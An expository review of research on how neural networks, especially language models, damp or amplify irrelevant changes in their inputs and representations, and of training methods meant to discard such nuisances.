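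Experiments on GPT-2 Large suggest that the MLPs produce the plateaus instead. Holding the MLP outputs fixed while α changes removes the plateaus, whereas holding the attention outputs fixed barely affects them. A version of the model without layer normalisation has nearly identical plateaus, although its training started from the ordinary model. Plateaus also become flatter with each additional layer, as repeated use of g would predict. Finlayson and colleagues likewise attribute the effect mainly to MLPs, and they still found basins after removing all the preceding text except the start-of-text marker.

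The evidence therefore favours something the MLPs learn, but its purpose is less certain. A network that learns to sort many inputs into a few kinds of prediction could develop flat regions with steep edges even without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that the damping could reflect general robustness acquired in training, or a mechanism that returns activations to the range real text produces. The slightly raised values of p favour correction of individual features, but do not rule out these alternatives.

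### Layers that cancel and layers that can go missing

Some layers partly reverse what the previous layer added to the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not. In OLMo 7B, the pattern appeared only after about a fifth of pre-training, so it is learned.

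To test whether one layer responds to the other, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution up and down in Llama 3.1 8B. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. They then approximated the next layer's response to a small disturbance Δ. Along certain directions, the part of the response parallel to Δ is λΔ, so the disturbance in that direction becomes

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ.

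The next layer nearly removed disturbances along many of the directions most prominent in the earlier layer's contribution (λ near −1), but enlarged them by about 50% along others (λ near 0.5). Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible meanings for a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

This mechanism can't explain all plateaus, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, where Heimersheim and Mendel first reported plateaus. A disturbance can also vanish from its original direction while the layer writes its effects into other directions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that an injected vector's projection onto its original direction decays exponentially over later layers, but this decay alone doesn't show that the network damps the vector's effects.

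Language models can also tolerate much cruder disturbances. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But changing the first layer ruined the predictions, and so did swapping the last two layers of Pythia models.

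Skip connections can explain much of this robustness even if later layers don't correct errors. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 to a residual stream of length 50, deleting the layer changes the stream by only 2%, so later layers receive nearly the same input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) notes that image networks with skip connections still work when layers are deleted, while convolutional networks without them do not. Lad and colleagues also favour this explanation, and add that GPT-2 may be more robust than Pythia because it was trained with dropout.

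### Random pushes and adversarial examples

Random disturbances to a network's activations are a poor test of how it handles a change of lighting or wording. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given feature's direction, so a random disturbance hardly changes that feature. A change of lighting alters particular features, possibly by a large amount. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that disturbances along the directions they used for wealth and gender affected later layers more than random disturbances of the same size. A network could therefore damp random disturbances over a wide range of sizes and still respond strongly to a change of lighting.

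Damping also doesn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant changes. The function g removes a reading of 0.2 whether it comes from interference or from a faint but real sign of a dog.

Later layers also amplify small changes to an activation at the edge of a region. Finlayson and colleagues gave a language model the harmless question "Why is the sky blue?" and moved the activation at the first token of its answer into a basin associated with refusals. The model then refused to answer, even though they did not intervene at any later position. That push was fairly strong, but a much smaller one could be enough for an activation already close to an edge.

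The best-known failures of this kind are adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.01. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the score moves by 1, a hundred times as much, so tests with random noise would miss this sensitivity.

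Attackers may also be able to exploit interference between features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are present at once, while an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. Three of them at full strength add 0.3 to the readout for "dog". An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real dog would. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes the same distinction for theoretical guarantees. These guarantees average over sets of active features chosen independently of the feature directions, and they can fail when an adversary chooses the set.

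In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper is cautious about applying this result to real networks, because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition, as the pixel calculation does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) extends the experiments to the image classifier ResNet-18 and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

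*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that training a network to resist attacks reduces the number of features when the task is hard and the network has little capacity, but can increase it when the task is easy and the network has capacity to spare. This suggests that superposition isn't the main cause of vulnerability to attacks, because if it were, such training should always reduce superposition.

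## Do changes of wording, format or language stop at some layer?

For a language model, changing a text while keeping its meaning is the natural counterpart of a change of lighting. "What is the official language of France?" and "Which language holds official status in France?" have the same answer, so the difference in wording is a nuisance. A layer that shields later computation from wording should pass two tests.

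Let r(x) be the representation of prompt x at that layer, x′ a rewording of x, and u a prompt with a different meaning. The first test is closeness:

sim(r(x), r(x′)) > sim(r(x), r(u)),

where sim is a measure such as cosine similarity. The comparison with u is necessary because all the vectors in a layer may be similar to one another. The second is the causal test applied to wording: if part of r(x′) replaces the same part of r(x), the answer should stay the same.

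A layer can represent two phrasings of a question similarly even though the later layers answer them differently. Suppose the later layers answer "French" when some number in the representation is below 0.5 and "Latin" when it is above. Two phrasings at 0.48 and 0.52 are close compared with a different question at 3, but they get different answers. Researchers also usually report closeness as an average over many pairs, and a good average can include a few bad failures.

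### Separating meaning from wording

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, tried to split representations into a part that follows meaning and a part that follows wording. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with a starting sentence, 20 paraphrases of it and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For example, one group starts with a question about France's official language, and its sentences with a different meaning include a question about France's currency and one about the longest river in South America.

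For each group and layer, the method works as follows:

1. Record the activations at the last token of every sentence, and subtract those of the starting sentence.
2. For a direction v of length 1, calculate P(v), the average squared movement along v when the wording changes, and M(v), the same average when the meaning changes.
3. Find the directions with the largest ratio λ = M(v) / (P(v) + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
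4. Call the space spanned by the top 32 directions the invariant subspace, and everything at right angles to it the nuisance subspace.

If paraphrases typically move the representation by 0.1 along some direction and changes of meaning move it by 1, λ is about 1/0.01 = 100. If both move it by 0.5, λ is about 1.

Dasgupta and colleagues then calculated what they call nuisance energy from D, the difference between the average representations of two groups. Nuisance energy is the squared length of the part of D in the nuisance subspace, divided by the squared length of D. If D has length 10 and the nuisance part has length 1, the energy is 0.01.

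Across nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, the energies listed for three groups range from 0.0105 to 0.0231. In a layer-by-layer comparison of five models, the energy never exceeded 0.014. With the 32 directions of greatest overall variation instead, the energy was between 0.26 and 0.73 at every layer after the initial token vectors.

Nuisance energy measures how much of the difference between two meanings falls outside the chosen directions, not, despite its name, how far a paraphrase moves the representation. It is also low from the first layer, where information from the rest of the sentence has had only one opportunity to reach the last token. Low nuisance energy therefore can't identify a layer where wording stops mattering. But the largest values of λ generally rise with depth, which suggests that meaning and wording become easier to separate in the middle and late layers.

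Some of the separation follows from the method, which sets the two subspaces at right angles and selects directions for their high λ. Dasgupta and colleagues guard against this by selecting directions with half of the variants and testing on the other half. But that leaves only 10 paraphrases per group for the selection, in models that mostly have 4,096 activations per position. Ten paraphrases can't move the representation along more than 10 independent directions, so most directions look stable because no paraphrase in the sample moved the representation along them. Likewise, 10 changes of meaning can give at most 10 of the 32 selected directions a λ above zero.

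Their swap experiments are more informative. They replaced one part of the last token's activations with the same part from another sentence in the group and measured the change in next-token probabilities as KL divergence.

| Part replaced | Taken from | Llama-3-8B | Range over nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | A paraphrase | 0.040 | 0.034–0.052 |
| Invariant | A different meaning | 0.360 | 0.337–0.427 |
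| Nuisance | A paraphrase | 0.138 | 0.118–0.149 |
| Nuisance | A different meaning | 0.114 | 0.109–0.138 |

The invariant part behaves as its name suggests, since a change of meaning affects the output about nine times as much as a paraphrase. But exchanging the nuisance parts of two paraphrases changes the output about three times as much as exchanging their invariant parts. Later layers therefore use the nuisance part, which is supposed to carry only wording. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that this part probably retains some meaning. Some of the change may also be harmless, because they measured the next token and not the eventual answer, and a model may reasonably begin its reply differently when the question is worded differently.

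Nuisance swaps had larger effects at deeper layers, the opposite of what one would expect if the influence of wording stopped at some layer. But the swaps changed only the last position, so after an early swap, later layers could still retrieve the original wording from the other positions. This could make the effects of early swaps look smaller than they are.

### One concept in several languages

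Translation changes nearly every token, so it is a harder test than paraphrasing. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through four models. A sentence and its translation had more similar representations than mismatched sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. This was also true of BLOOM, a multilingual model without a dominant training language. Wu and colleagues propose that models map different languages, as well as code, images and sound, into a shared space of meanings.

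They also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to get next-token probabilities. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word between layers 17 and 31, and the Chinese word became more probable only at the end.

The shared space affects the output too. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's activations as it continued Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the sentiment of the continuation about as well as a difference computed from the Spanish or Chinese words.

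In 2025, Anthropic published a study on its Transformer Circuits Thread that traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers used a trained substitute for parts of the model to identify the features involved. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. But only 10 appeared in all three diagrams of what influenced the answer, after the researchers had removed the less influential features. The model therefore represented more in common across the three languages than it used to produce the answer.

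The researchers also replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language each time. They had to set the new features to six times their normal strength, so the result shows that the later layers can use these features in any language, but not that they do so at normal strength.

To see how widely features are shared across languages, Anthropic researchers compared translated paragraphs by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that the sharing increases with model size.

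The model still needs information about the prompt's language, because it has to answer a French prompt in French. The language therefore matters for the next token even when it is irrelevant to the concept. The output should change in step with the input, a property mathematicians call equivariance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, separate features in the first few layers track the language, and replacing them changes the language of the answer but not its meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that the language of the answer can be switched in a similar way in other models, using a small set of language features in the final layers. Language information is therefore available both before and after the layers where content is most widely shared.

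Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether content and language can vary independently. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

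- At layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
- At layers 12 to 16, it gave the Italian word for "lemon".
- At later layers, it gave the Italian word for "book".

So the output language reaches the last position before the concept does, though Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the reverse order.

In a second experiment, they replaced the activations at the word to be translated from a given layer onward. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book" if the replacement began by layer 15. A researcher can therefore change the concept without changing the output language.

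This still leaves two possibilities. The model might represent a concept separately from its language, or it might have a different representation of "book" for every language and a different procedure for every pair of languages. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the representations of a concept from prompts in five input languages. If the representation of concept C in language ℓ is z_C + z_ℓ, the average is

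z_C + (z_ℓ₁ + … + z_ℓ₅)/5,

which keeps the concept intact. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should be a muddle that the model can't translate. In fact, the average made the correct Chinese word more probable than a representation from a single prompt did. Averaging over different prompts in the same language pair did not help, so the improvement wasn't just a matter of using more prompts. Five other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, also improved.

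This is good evidence that later layers can use a concept whatever language it came from. But the formula shows that averaging blends the language components rather than removing them. The experiments cover only simple words, and because the results are averages over 200 examples, they don't rule out failures on particular words.

### When the format changes the answer

If middle layers captured only the meaning of a prompt, its layout shouldn't affect the answer. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues tested this by changing details such as spacing, capital letters and separators. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recounts that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was only 6.4.

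Later measurements showed similar effects. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. It also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) notes from earlier work that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question also matters.

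Irrelevant content can have an even larger effect. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) revisits the task in which GPT-2 Small must identify whether Mary or John receives an object. Swapping one object phrase for another changed the model's accuracy by 85 points, although the object does not affect who receives it.

More capable models seem to be less sensitive to such changes. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on prompts in plain text and three structured formats. No format was best everywhere, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, though still somewhat sensitive. Most of the large effects above come from models that are now old or small, so they provide little evidence about how sensitive the strongest current models are.

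A change of format can lower measured accuracy by changing only how the model writes its answer, not the answer itself. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five kinds of instruction about how to write the answer, collecting 140,000 responses in total. Differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the scoring program could extract an answer from the response.

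### Where wording gets through

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) compared how language models represent differently worded versions of the same questions across layers. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the representations of two versions grew from nearly 0 to about 70 over the layers. In an image classifier, by contrast, images of the same class moved closer together over most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them.

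The measurements don't fully support this conclusion. For the image classifier, the researchers scaled every vector to length 1, which limits the distance between any two to 2. A distance of 70 shows that they didn't do this for the language model, so the growth may only reflect longer vectors in later layers. They also didn't compare the distances with distances between different questions, as the closeness test requires.

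Liu and Chu use the gradient to relate the distance between two representations to the output. To first order, the correct answer's log probability can change by at most that distance times the length of the gradient. A small product therefore guarantees a small change, but the change can also be small when the product is large, because the difference between the representations may be nearly orthogonal to the gradient. When they made the two representations equal at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording. This confirms that the difference passes through that layer, but not that its size determines its effect.

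Other studies examine individual failures layer by layer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used the logit lens on questions that a model answered correctly until someone paraphrased them. The model's preference for the right answer was similar for both versions in early and middle layers but diverged in later ones. This doesn't prove that the later layers caused the error, since they may have acted on an earlier difference that the logit lens couldn't detect.

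*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced part of one failure to a single feature at layer 17 of MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. The feature responds to whether a question asks if a finding is present or if it can be excluded. In one example, patching this feature recovered 28% of the shift between "yes" and "no", compared with 8% for control features, so most of the effect must have bypassed it. Responding to this distinction is sometimes correct, since "Is there a fracture?" and "Can we exclude a fracture?" call for opposite answers.

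The most systematic attempt is by Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*. They took 677 school mathematics problems and changed either the characters' names or how numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the new version. For each pair, they used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the most likely token differed between the two versions. For 60 flipped problems per model, they then replaced the new version's activations at the changed tokens with the original's, one layer at a time.

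| Model | Flips, names | Flips, numbers | First differing layer, flipped | First differing layer, not flipped | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 9.1 | 11.6 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 13.0 | 14.7 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 17.2 | 19.5 | 0 of 60 |

Han and colleagues interpret the last column as showing that failures pass through a narrow route in Llama-3 and through many routes in the other two models. I doubt that this explains a recovery rate of zero, because replacing the changed tokens' activations at a very early layer nearly restores the original prompt, so it should usually restore the answer. The rate may be zero because "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens, so that positions in the two prompts don't line up.

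Comparing flipped problems with stable ones is more useful. In Mistral-7B, the two versions' logit-lens predictions differed about 1.7 times as much for flipped problems as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as much at the last layer. The same network therefore keeps the effect of a new name or number format small in some problems and amplifies it in others. Small differences in the starting activations could have a large effect if those activations are near the edge of a stable region.

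These studies suggest that versions of a prompt with the same meaning have similar representations on average, most clearly for translations in the middle layers. They don't show that the representation stays the same for each prompt, and no study has found a layer after which wording reliably stops affecting the answer.

Two instructions can give the same logit-lens reading at a layer without having become equivalent by then. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B had to count repeated tokens, and the right answer was 10. It answered 14 with the original instruction and 10 with a "how many" version. In both cases, the logit lens decoded 10 from the residual stream entering layer 26, but something else in the residual stream still distinguished the two instructions and changed the answer.

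## Can training produce a representation that shields later computation?

Ordinary training leaves much irrelevant information in a network's representations, so researchers have added terms to the training loss to help remove it. The methods differ mainly in what one must know about the nuisance beforehand. Some need only task labels, while others need examples of changes that don't matter or a label for the nuisance on every training example.

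### Charging for every bit

The information bottleneck requires no knowledge of the nuisance because it penalises all information about the input. But its penalty, I(z;x), is hard to calculate in a large network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, get around this by adding noise. For each input x, the early layers output a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every activation, and the later layers receive

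z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε,

where ε is fresh noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training minimises the average over examples of

−log q(y|z) + β·KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)].

The first term is the usual prediction loss, which is small when the later layers, q, give the correct label a high probability. In the second term, p(z|x) is the distribution of z for one input, and r(z) is a fixed reference distribution, here the same normal distribution as the noise. The average KL divergence between them is at least I(z;x), so reducing it limits how much information z can contain about the input.

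If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every input, an activation is pure noise and its penalty is zero. To pass information, the early layers must spread the means apart or shrink the noise, and both increase the penalty. If an activation's total variance stays at 1, the penalty averages 1 bit for a constant σ of 0.5 and about 3.3 bits for a constant σ of 0.1. As in Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy networks, later layers can't rely on differences much smaller than the noise.

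On MNIST's handwritten digits, this method misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. It did best with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the upper limit on I(z;x) was roughly 10 to 100 bits. Identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits, so the bottleneck theorem still allows z to contain many bits about nuisances such as slant and stroke thickness. The true amount may be lower, since the penalty is only an upper limit. Raising β above about 0.01 pushed the information below 3.3 bits, and the error rate rose sharply.

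The limit also applies only to a single noisy sample of z. Reading μ(x) directly avoids the noise, and averaging many samples for the same input reduces it.

*Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016) uses a loss of the same form but multiplies the activations by noise instead of adding it. The network sets the strength of the noise separately for each input. On images containing a digit and 21 distractors, networks with a larger β discarded nuisance information in earlier layers. Achille and Soatto note that the resulting representation may not be the best possible, because they consider only this kind of noise.

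### Showing the network which changes don't matter

If a researcher can produce the irrelevant changes, the network can learn from examples of them. Data augmentation alters training images, for instance by cropping or brightening them, while keeping the label the same. Contrastive learning also uses altered images but doesn't need labels. It trains the network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same photograph and dissimilar representations to different photographs. The second requirement prevents the network from succeeding by giving every photograph the same representation.

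In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved conditions under which training on pairs of images, each an original and an altered version, separates content from style. They assume that an image is an invertible function of its content c and style s, and that the alterations never change c but can change every part of s. If the representation has exactly as many dimensions as c, is the same for both versions of an image, and otherwise spreads out as evenly as possible, then it is an invertible function of c alone. Style may depend on content, so the representation can still reveal whatever c reveals about s.

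A researcher who brightens photographs but never moves their shadows violates the second condition. The shadows fall in the same place in both versions, so training doesn't lead the network to treat their position as style.

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares joint embedding, the family of methods that includes contrastive learning, with reconstruction, where the network must restore the original input from an altered version. For linear networks, the paper calculates how well the alterations must match the nuisance.

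Suppose the input has one useful direction with variance 1 and one nuisance direction with variance v, and the representation can keep only one of them. The alterations add noise of variance 1 to the useful direction and α²v to the nuisance direction. Joint embedding keeps the direction in which the original variance is the larger share of the total variance. That share is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for the useful direction and v/(v + α²v) = 1/(1 + α²) for the nuisance direction. Joint embedding therefore keeps the useful direction if α² > 1, for any v.

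Reconstruction also favors larger variation, because restoring a large component reduces the error more. It keeps the useful direction only if α² > 2v − 1. A weak nuisance with v = 0.25 satisfies this for any α, but with v = 4, α² must exceed 7. More data doesn't remove either requirement. But a linear network trained on task labels can learn to ignore the nuisance from enough examples, whatever the alterations.

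Van Assel and colleagues compared MAE, a reconstruction method, with DINO, a joint-embedding method, on photographs with five levels of pixelation, noise or blur. From the mildest to the most severe level, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE and 10.5% for DINO. With pixelation, MAE's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.8% and DINO's from 68.7% to 60.2%. Joint embedding was more robust, but it did not shield the classifier from the corruption. MAE and DINO are also usually trained with different image alterations, which may explain part of the gap.

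### Removing a labelled nuisance

When each training example has a nuisance label, one can train a second network, called an adversary, to predict the nuisance from the representation. The early layers learn to help the task and hinder the adversary by minimising

task loss − λ × adversary's loss,

while the adversary learns to minimise its own loss. In practice, the adversary passes its gradient back to the early layers with the sign reversed.

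A conditional bottleneck uses the nuisance label differently. Since z is computed from x alone,

I(z;n) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|n).

The training therefore penalises z for carrying information about the input but rewards it for helping to reconstruct the input when the nuisance n is already known. Since n is supplied separately for the reconstruction, storing it in z would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

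In *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019) compared both approaches with two methods that use no nuisance labels. The task was to recognise MNIST digits rotated by one of five angles between −45° and 45°. They then tested how well a separate classifier could predict the angle from the representation. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

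| Method | Uses rotation labels | Digit accuracy, training angles | Digit accuracy, ±65° | Accuracy at predicting rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary (CAI) | Yes | 95.8% | 66.2% | 38.4% |
| Conditional bottleneck (CVIB) | Yes | 96.0% | 67.4% | 38.2% |
| Earlier split representation (UAI) | No | 97.7% | 69.6% | 33.8% |
| Jaiswal and colleagues (DSF-H) | No | 98.1% | 73.2% | 20.0% |

The two methods that were given the rotation left the most information about it in the representation. Jaiswal and colleagues' method uses two representations, z_p for predicting the digit and z_n for everything else. The two together must reconstruct the image, while the loss limits the information in z_p and penalises any dependence between them. Information about the rotation therefore moves to z_n, which the digit classifier doesn't use. Nothing in the split-memory transformer's training encourages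 this separation.

Although rotation could be predicted from z_p only at chance level, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 73.2% when the digits were rotated by 65°, further than any training image. A test of whether z_p is independent of rotation applies only to the angles tested.

An adversary's failure during training is weak evidence that the information has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg showed this in 2018 with text classifiers whose adversaries were trained to predict facts about the writer, such as gender or age. The adversaries ended up at chance, but new classifiers trained afterwards on the finished representations did substantially better. This may be because the early layers keep changing in response to one particular adversary during training, so they can defeat it without removing the information, while a new classifier learns from a representation that no longer changes.

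### When the nuisance goes with the label

So far, the nuisance could be independent of the label. Suppose instead that half of the photographs in a dataset show dogs and half show mugs, and that 90% of the dogs but only 10% of the mugs are on grass. Grass then matches the label 90% of the time. A representation that consists of nothing but the correct label still reveals

1 − H(0.9, 0.1) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

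about the grass, where H(0.9, 0.1) is the entropy of a choice with those probabilities.

An adversary that pushes I(z;n) to zero would have to destroy this information, and with it much of the information about the label. If z is independent of grass, the classifier must answer "dog" for the same share p of photographs with and without grass. But dogs appear in 90% of the photographs with grass and 10% of those without. The classifier therefore makes errors on at least |0.9 − p| of the first group and |p − 0.1| of the second. These add up to at least 0.8, and the groups are equally large, so the classifier gets at least 40% of all photographs wrong, even though each one clearly shows either a dog or a mug.

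Almudévar and Ortega instead require the representation to be independent of grass given the label. This allows 100% accuracy, because a copy of the label meets the requirement. One can train for it by giving the adversary the correct label, so that the representation helps the adversary only if it contains information about grass that the label doesn't provide.

This depends on having enough exceptions. A balanced set of 1,000 such photographs contains only 50 dogs away from grass and 50 mugs on grass. If the network can memorise those 100, we can't tell from the training data whether it recognises dogs or grass.

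Jaiswal and colleagues point out that methods without nuisance labels can't remove a factor that helps predict the target label, because nothing marks that factor as unwanted.

### Bottlenecks made of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people have chosen, such as "has a handle", and then computes the label from those predictions alone. The predictions form a cut, and each one has a name, so they look like an interface that people designed.

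But the predictions are usually probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. Scores of 0.91 and 0.92 for "has a handle" both mean yes, but a later layer can learn to treat them differently. If training adjusts the early and late layers together, small differences in the scores can come to encode information about the label that none of the concepts describes, or information about the lighting.

Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found that such models encode information beyond their named concepts, and that natural remedies only partly prevent this. Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 limits 20 concepts to at most 20 bits, but the pattern of mistakes can still carry unintended information. If the model wrongly predicts "has a handle" mostly at night, that error gives the later layers some information about the time of day.

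### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from sequences such as video without any labels. An encoder f turns each image xₜ into a representation, and a predictor g tries to predict the next representation from the current one. Training minimises the average of

‖g(f(xₜ)) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR,

where R penalises representations that are the same for every input, since these would be trivially easy to predict. A reconstruction method has to produce the image itself, but JEPA can leave out details that it can't predict, such as the flicker of leaves.

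Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, gives a proof that reconstruction forces a representation to keep nuisances. Suppose an image x consists of a predictable signal S and an independent nuisance N. Minimising the reconstruction loss amounts to minimising

H(x|z) = H(x) − I(S;z) − I(N;z|S).

H(x) is fixed by the data, so every bit that z contains about the nuisance N lowers the loss. JEPA's loss involves only the next representation, so z can drop N without raising the loss if N doesn't help predict that representation.

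The proof shows that JEPA may discard the nuisance, not that it must. A reconstruction model with limited capacity keeps whatever reduces the error most, which could be the signal if the nuisance is weak. Huang extends the argument to models that predict the next image, but only for a nuisance that carries over from one image to the next. If the noise is new each time, z can't contain any information about the next image's noise, so keeping the current noise doesn't reduce the loss.

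In Huang's experiment, the nuisance did carry over, keeping 90% of its value at each step, plus new noise. Each observation had 20 numbers, which mixed this distractor with a four-dimensional signal. Huang then tested how well a linear probe could recover the signal and the distractor from a model's output, using R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. With the strongest distractor, JEPA scored 0.93 for the signal, compared with 0.50 for a variational autoencoder, which reconstructs the current observation.

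The probe also recovered some of the distractor from JEPA (0.18), though much less than from the autoencoder (0.62). Huang reports identical signal scores for JEPA with no distractor and with the strongest distractor, on both training and test data, so one pair may be a copying error.

### Nuisances that are easy to predict

Irrelevant details can be predictable. If the background behind a moving object stays still, it is perfectly predictable but irrelevant to the object's motion.

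Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested this with a million short videos of a moving dot. The background noise either changed in every frame or stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos. JEPA represented the dot's position well with changing noise but failed with fixed noise, even after the researchers tuned its settings for each noise level. Reconstruction worked with both kinds as long as the noise was no more than about 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

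They explain the failure with an encoder that copies the fixed noise and ignores the dot:

1. The noise is the same in the next frame, so a predictor that repeats its input makes no error.
2. The noise differs between videos, so the representation is not constant, and the penalty on constant representations is zero.
3. Different parts of the noise are independent, so a further penalty on redundant activations is zero too.

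The total loss is therefore zero. *H-JEPA* (2026) objects that this proves only that such an encoder reaches the minimum, not that training favours it, and gives a stronger version of the argument in which a distractor that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan, still can't be told apart from a fixed background. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) cites a related theoretical result that the encoder minimising an idealised predictive loss represents whatever changes most slowly.

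One remedy is to train the network to infer from two successive representations which action the agent took. In the dot experiment, this recovered the dot's position under every kind of noise, because the action moved the dot. But the method failed to represent extra dots that the agent did not control.

Whether JEPA keeps a feature also depends on the other features it represents. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, prove that, among the sets of features that fit the representation, an ideally trained JEPA keeps a set S with the highest

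I(S now; S at the next step).

Suppose the representation has room for two bits. A traffic light is red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now. Neither the light's colour nor the cyclist's motion predicts its own next value, but together they score 1 bit because the light determines what the cyclist does next. Two bits of random flicker score 0, so JEPA would encode the light and the cyclist rather than the flicker. But if the scene also has two bits of fixed background, those score 2, and JEPA would encode them instead.

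Levy and colleagues tested the idea with small collages of images and a three-dimensional representation. A randomly changing light became easier to decode from the representation as they made it more useful for predicting which image would change next. In another test, they added a loss for reconstructing one image, C. The representation then held almost as much information about a second image, D, which often copied C, as about C itself. An extra loss meant to keep a useful feature could therefore also keep a nuisance that helps predict it.

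### Merging states with the same rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and these provide a direct way to define what is irrelevant. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent futures. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance:

d(s,s′) = the maximum over actions a of |r(s,a) − r(s′,a)| + γ·W.

Here r is the reward, γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards, and W is the average distance between the possible next states when they are paired as closely as possible. If two views from a car differ only in the clouds, both terms are zero, so the views should have the same representation. When γ = 0.9, two states are 0.9 apart if their rewards are equal now and differ by 1 at the next step, and the states are equivalent after that.

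In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced DBC, a method that trains representations whose distances approximate such a metric. They tested it on simulated robots with natural videos playing in the background, and on a highway driving task with changing weather. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) reports that these representations were substantially more robust to distractors than those from reconstruction or contrastive learning. A trained network matches the metric only approximately, so equivalent states can still have slightly different representations.

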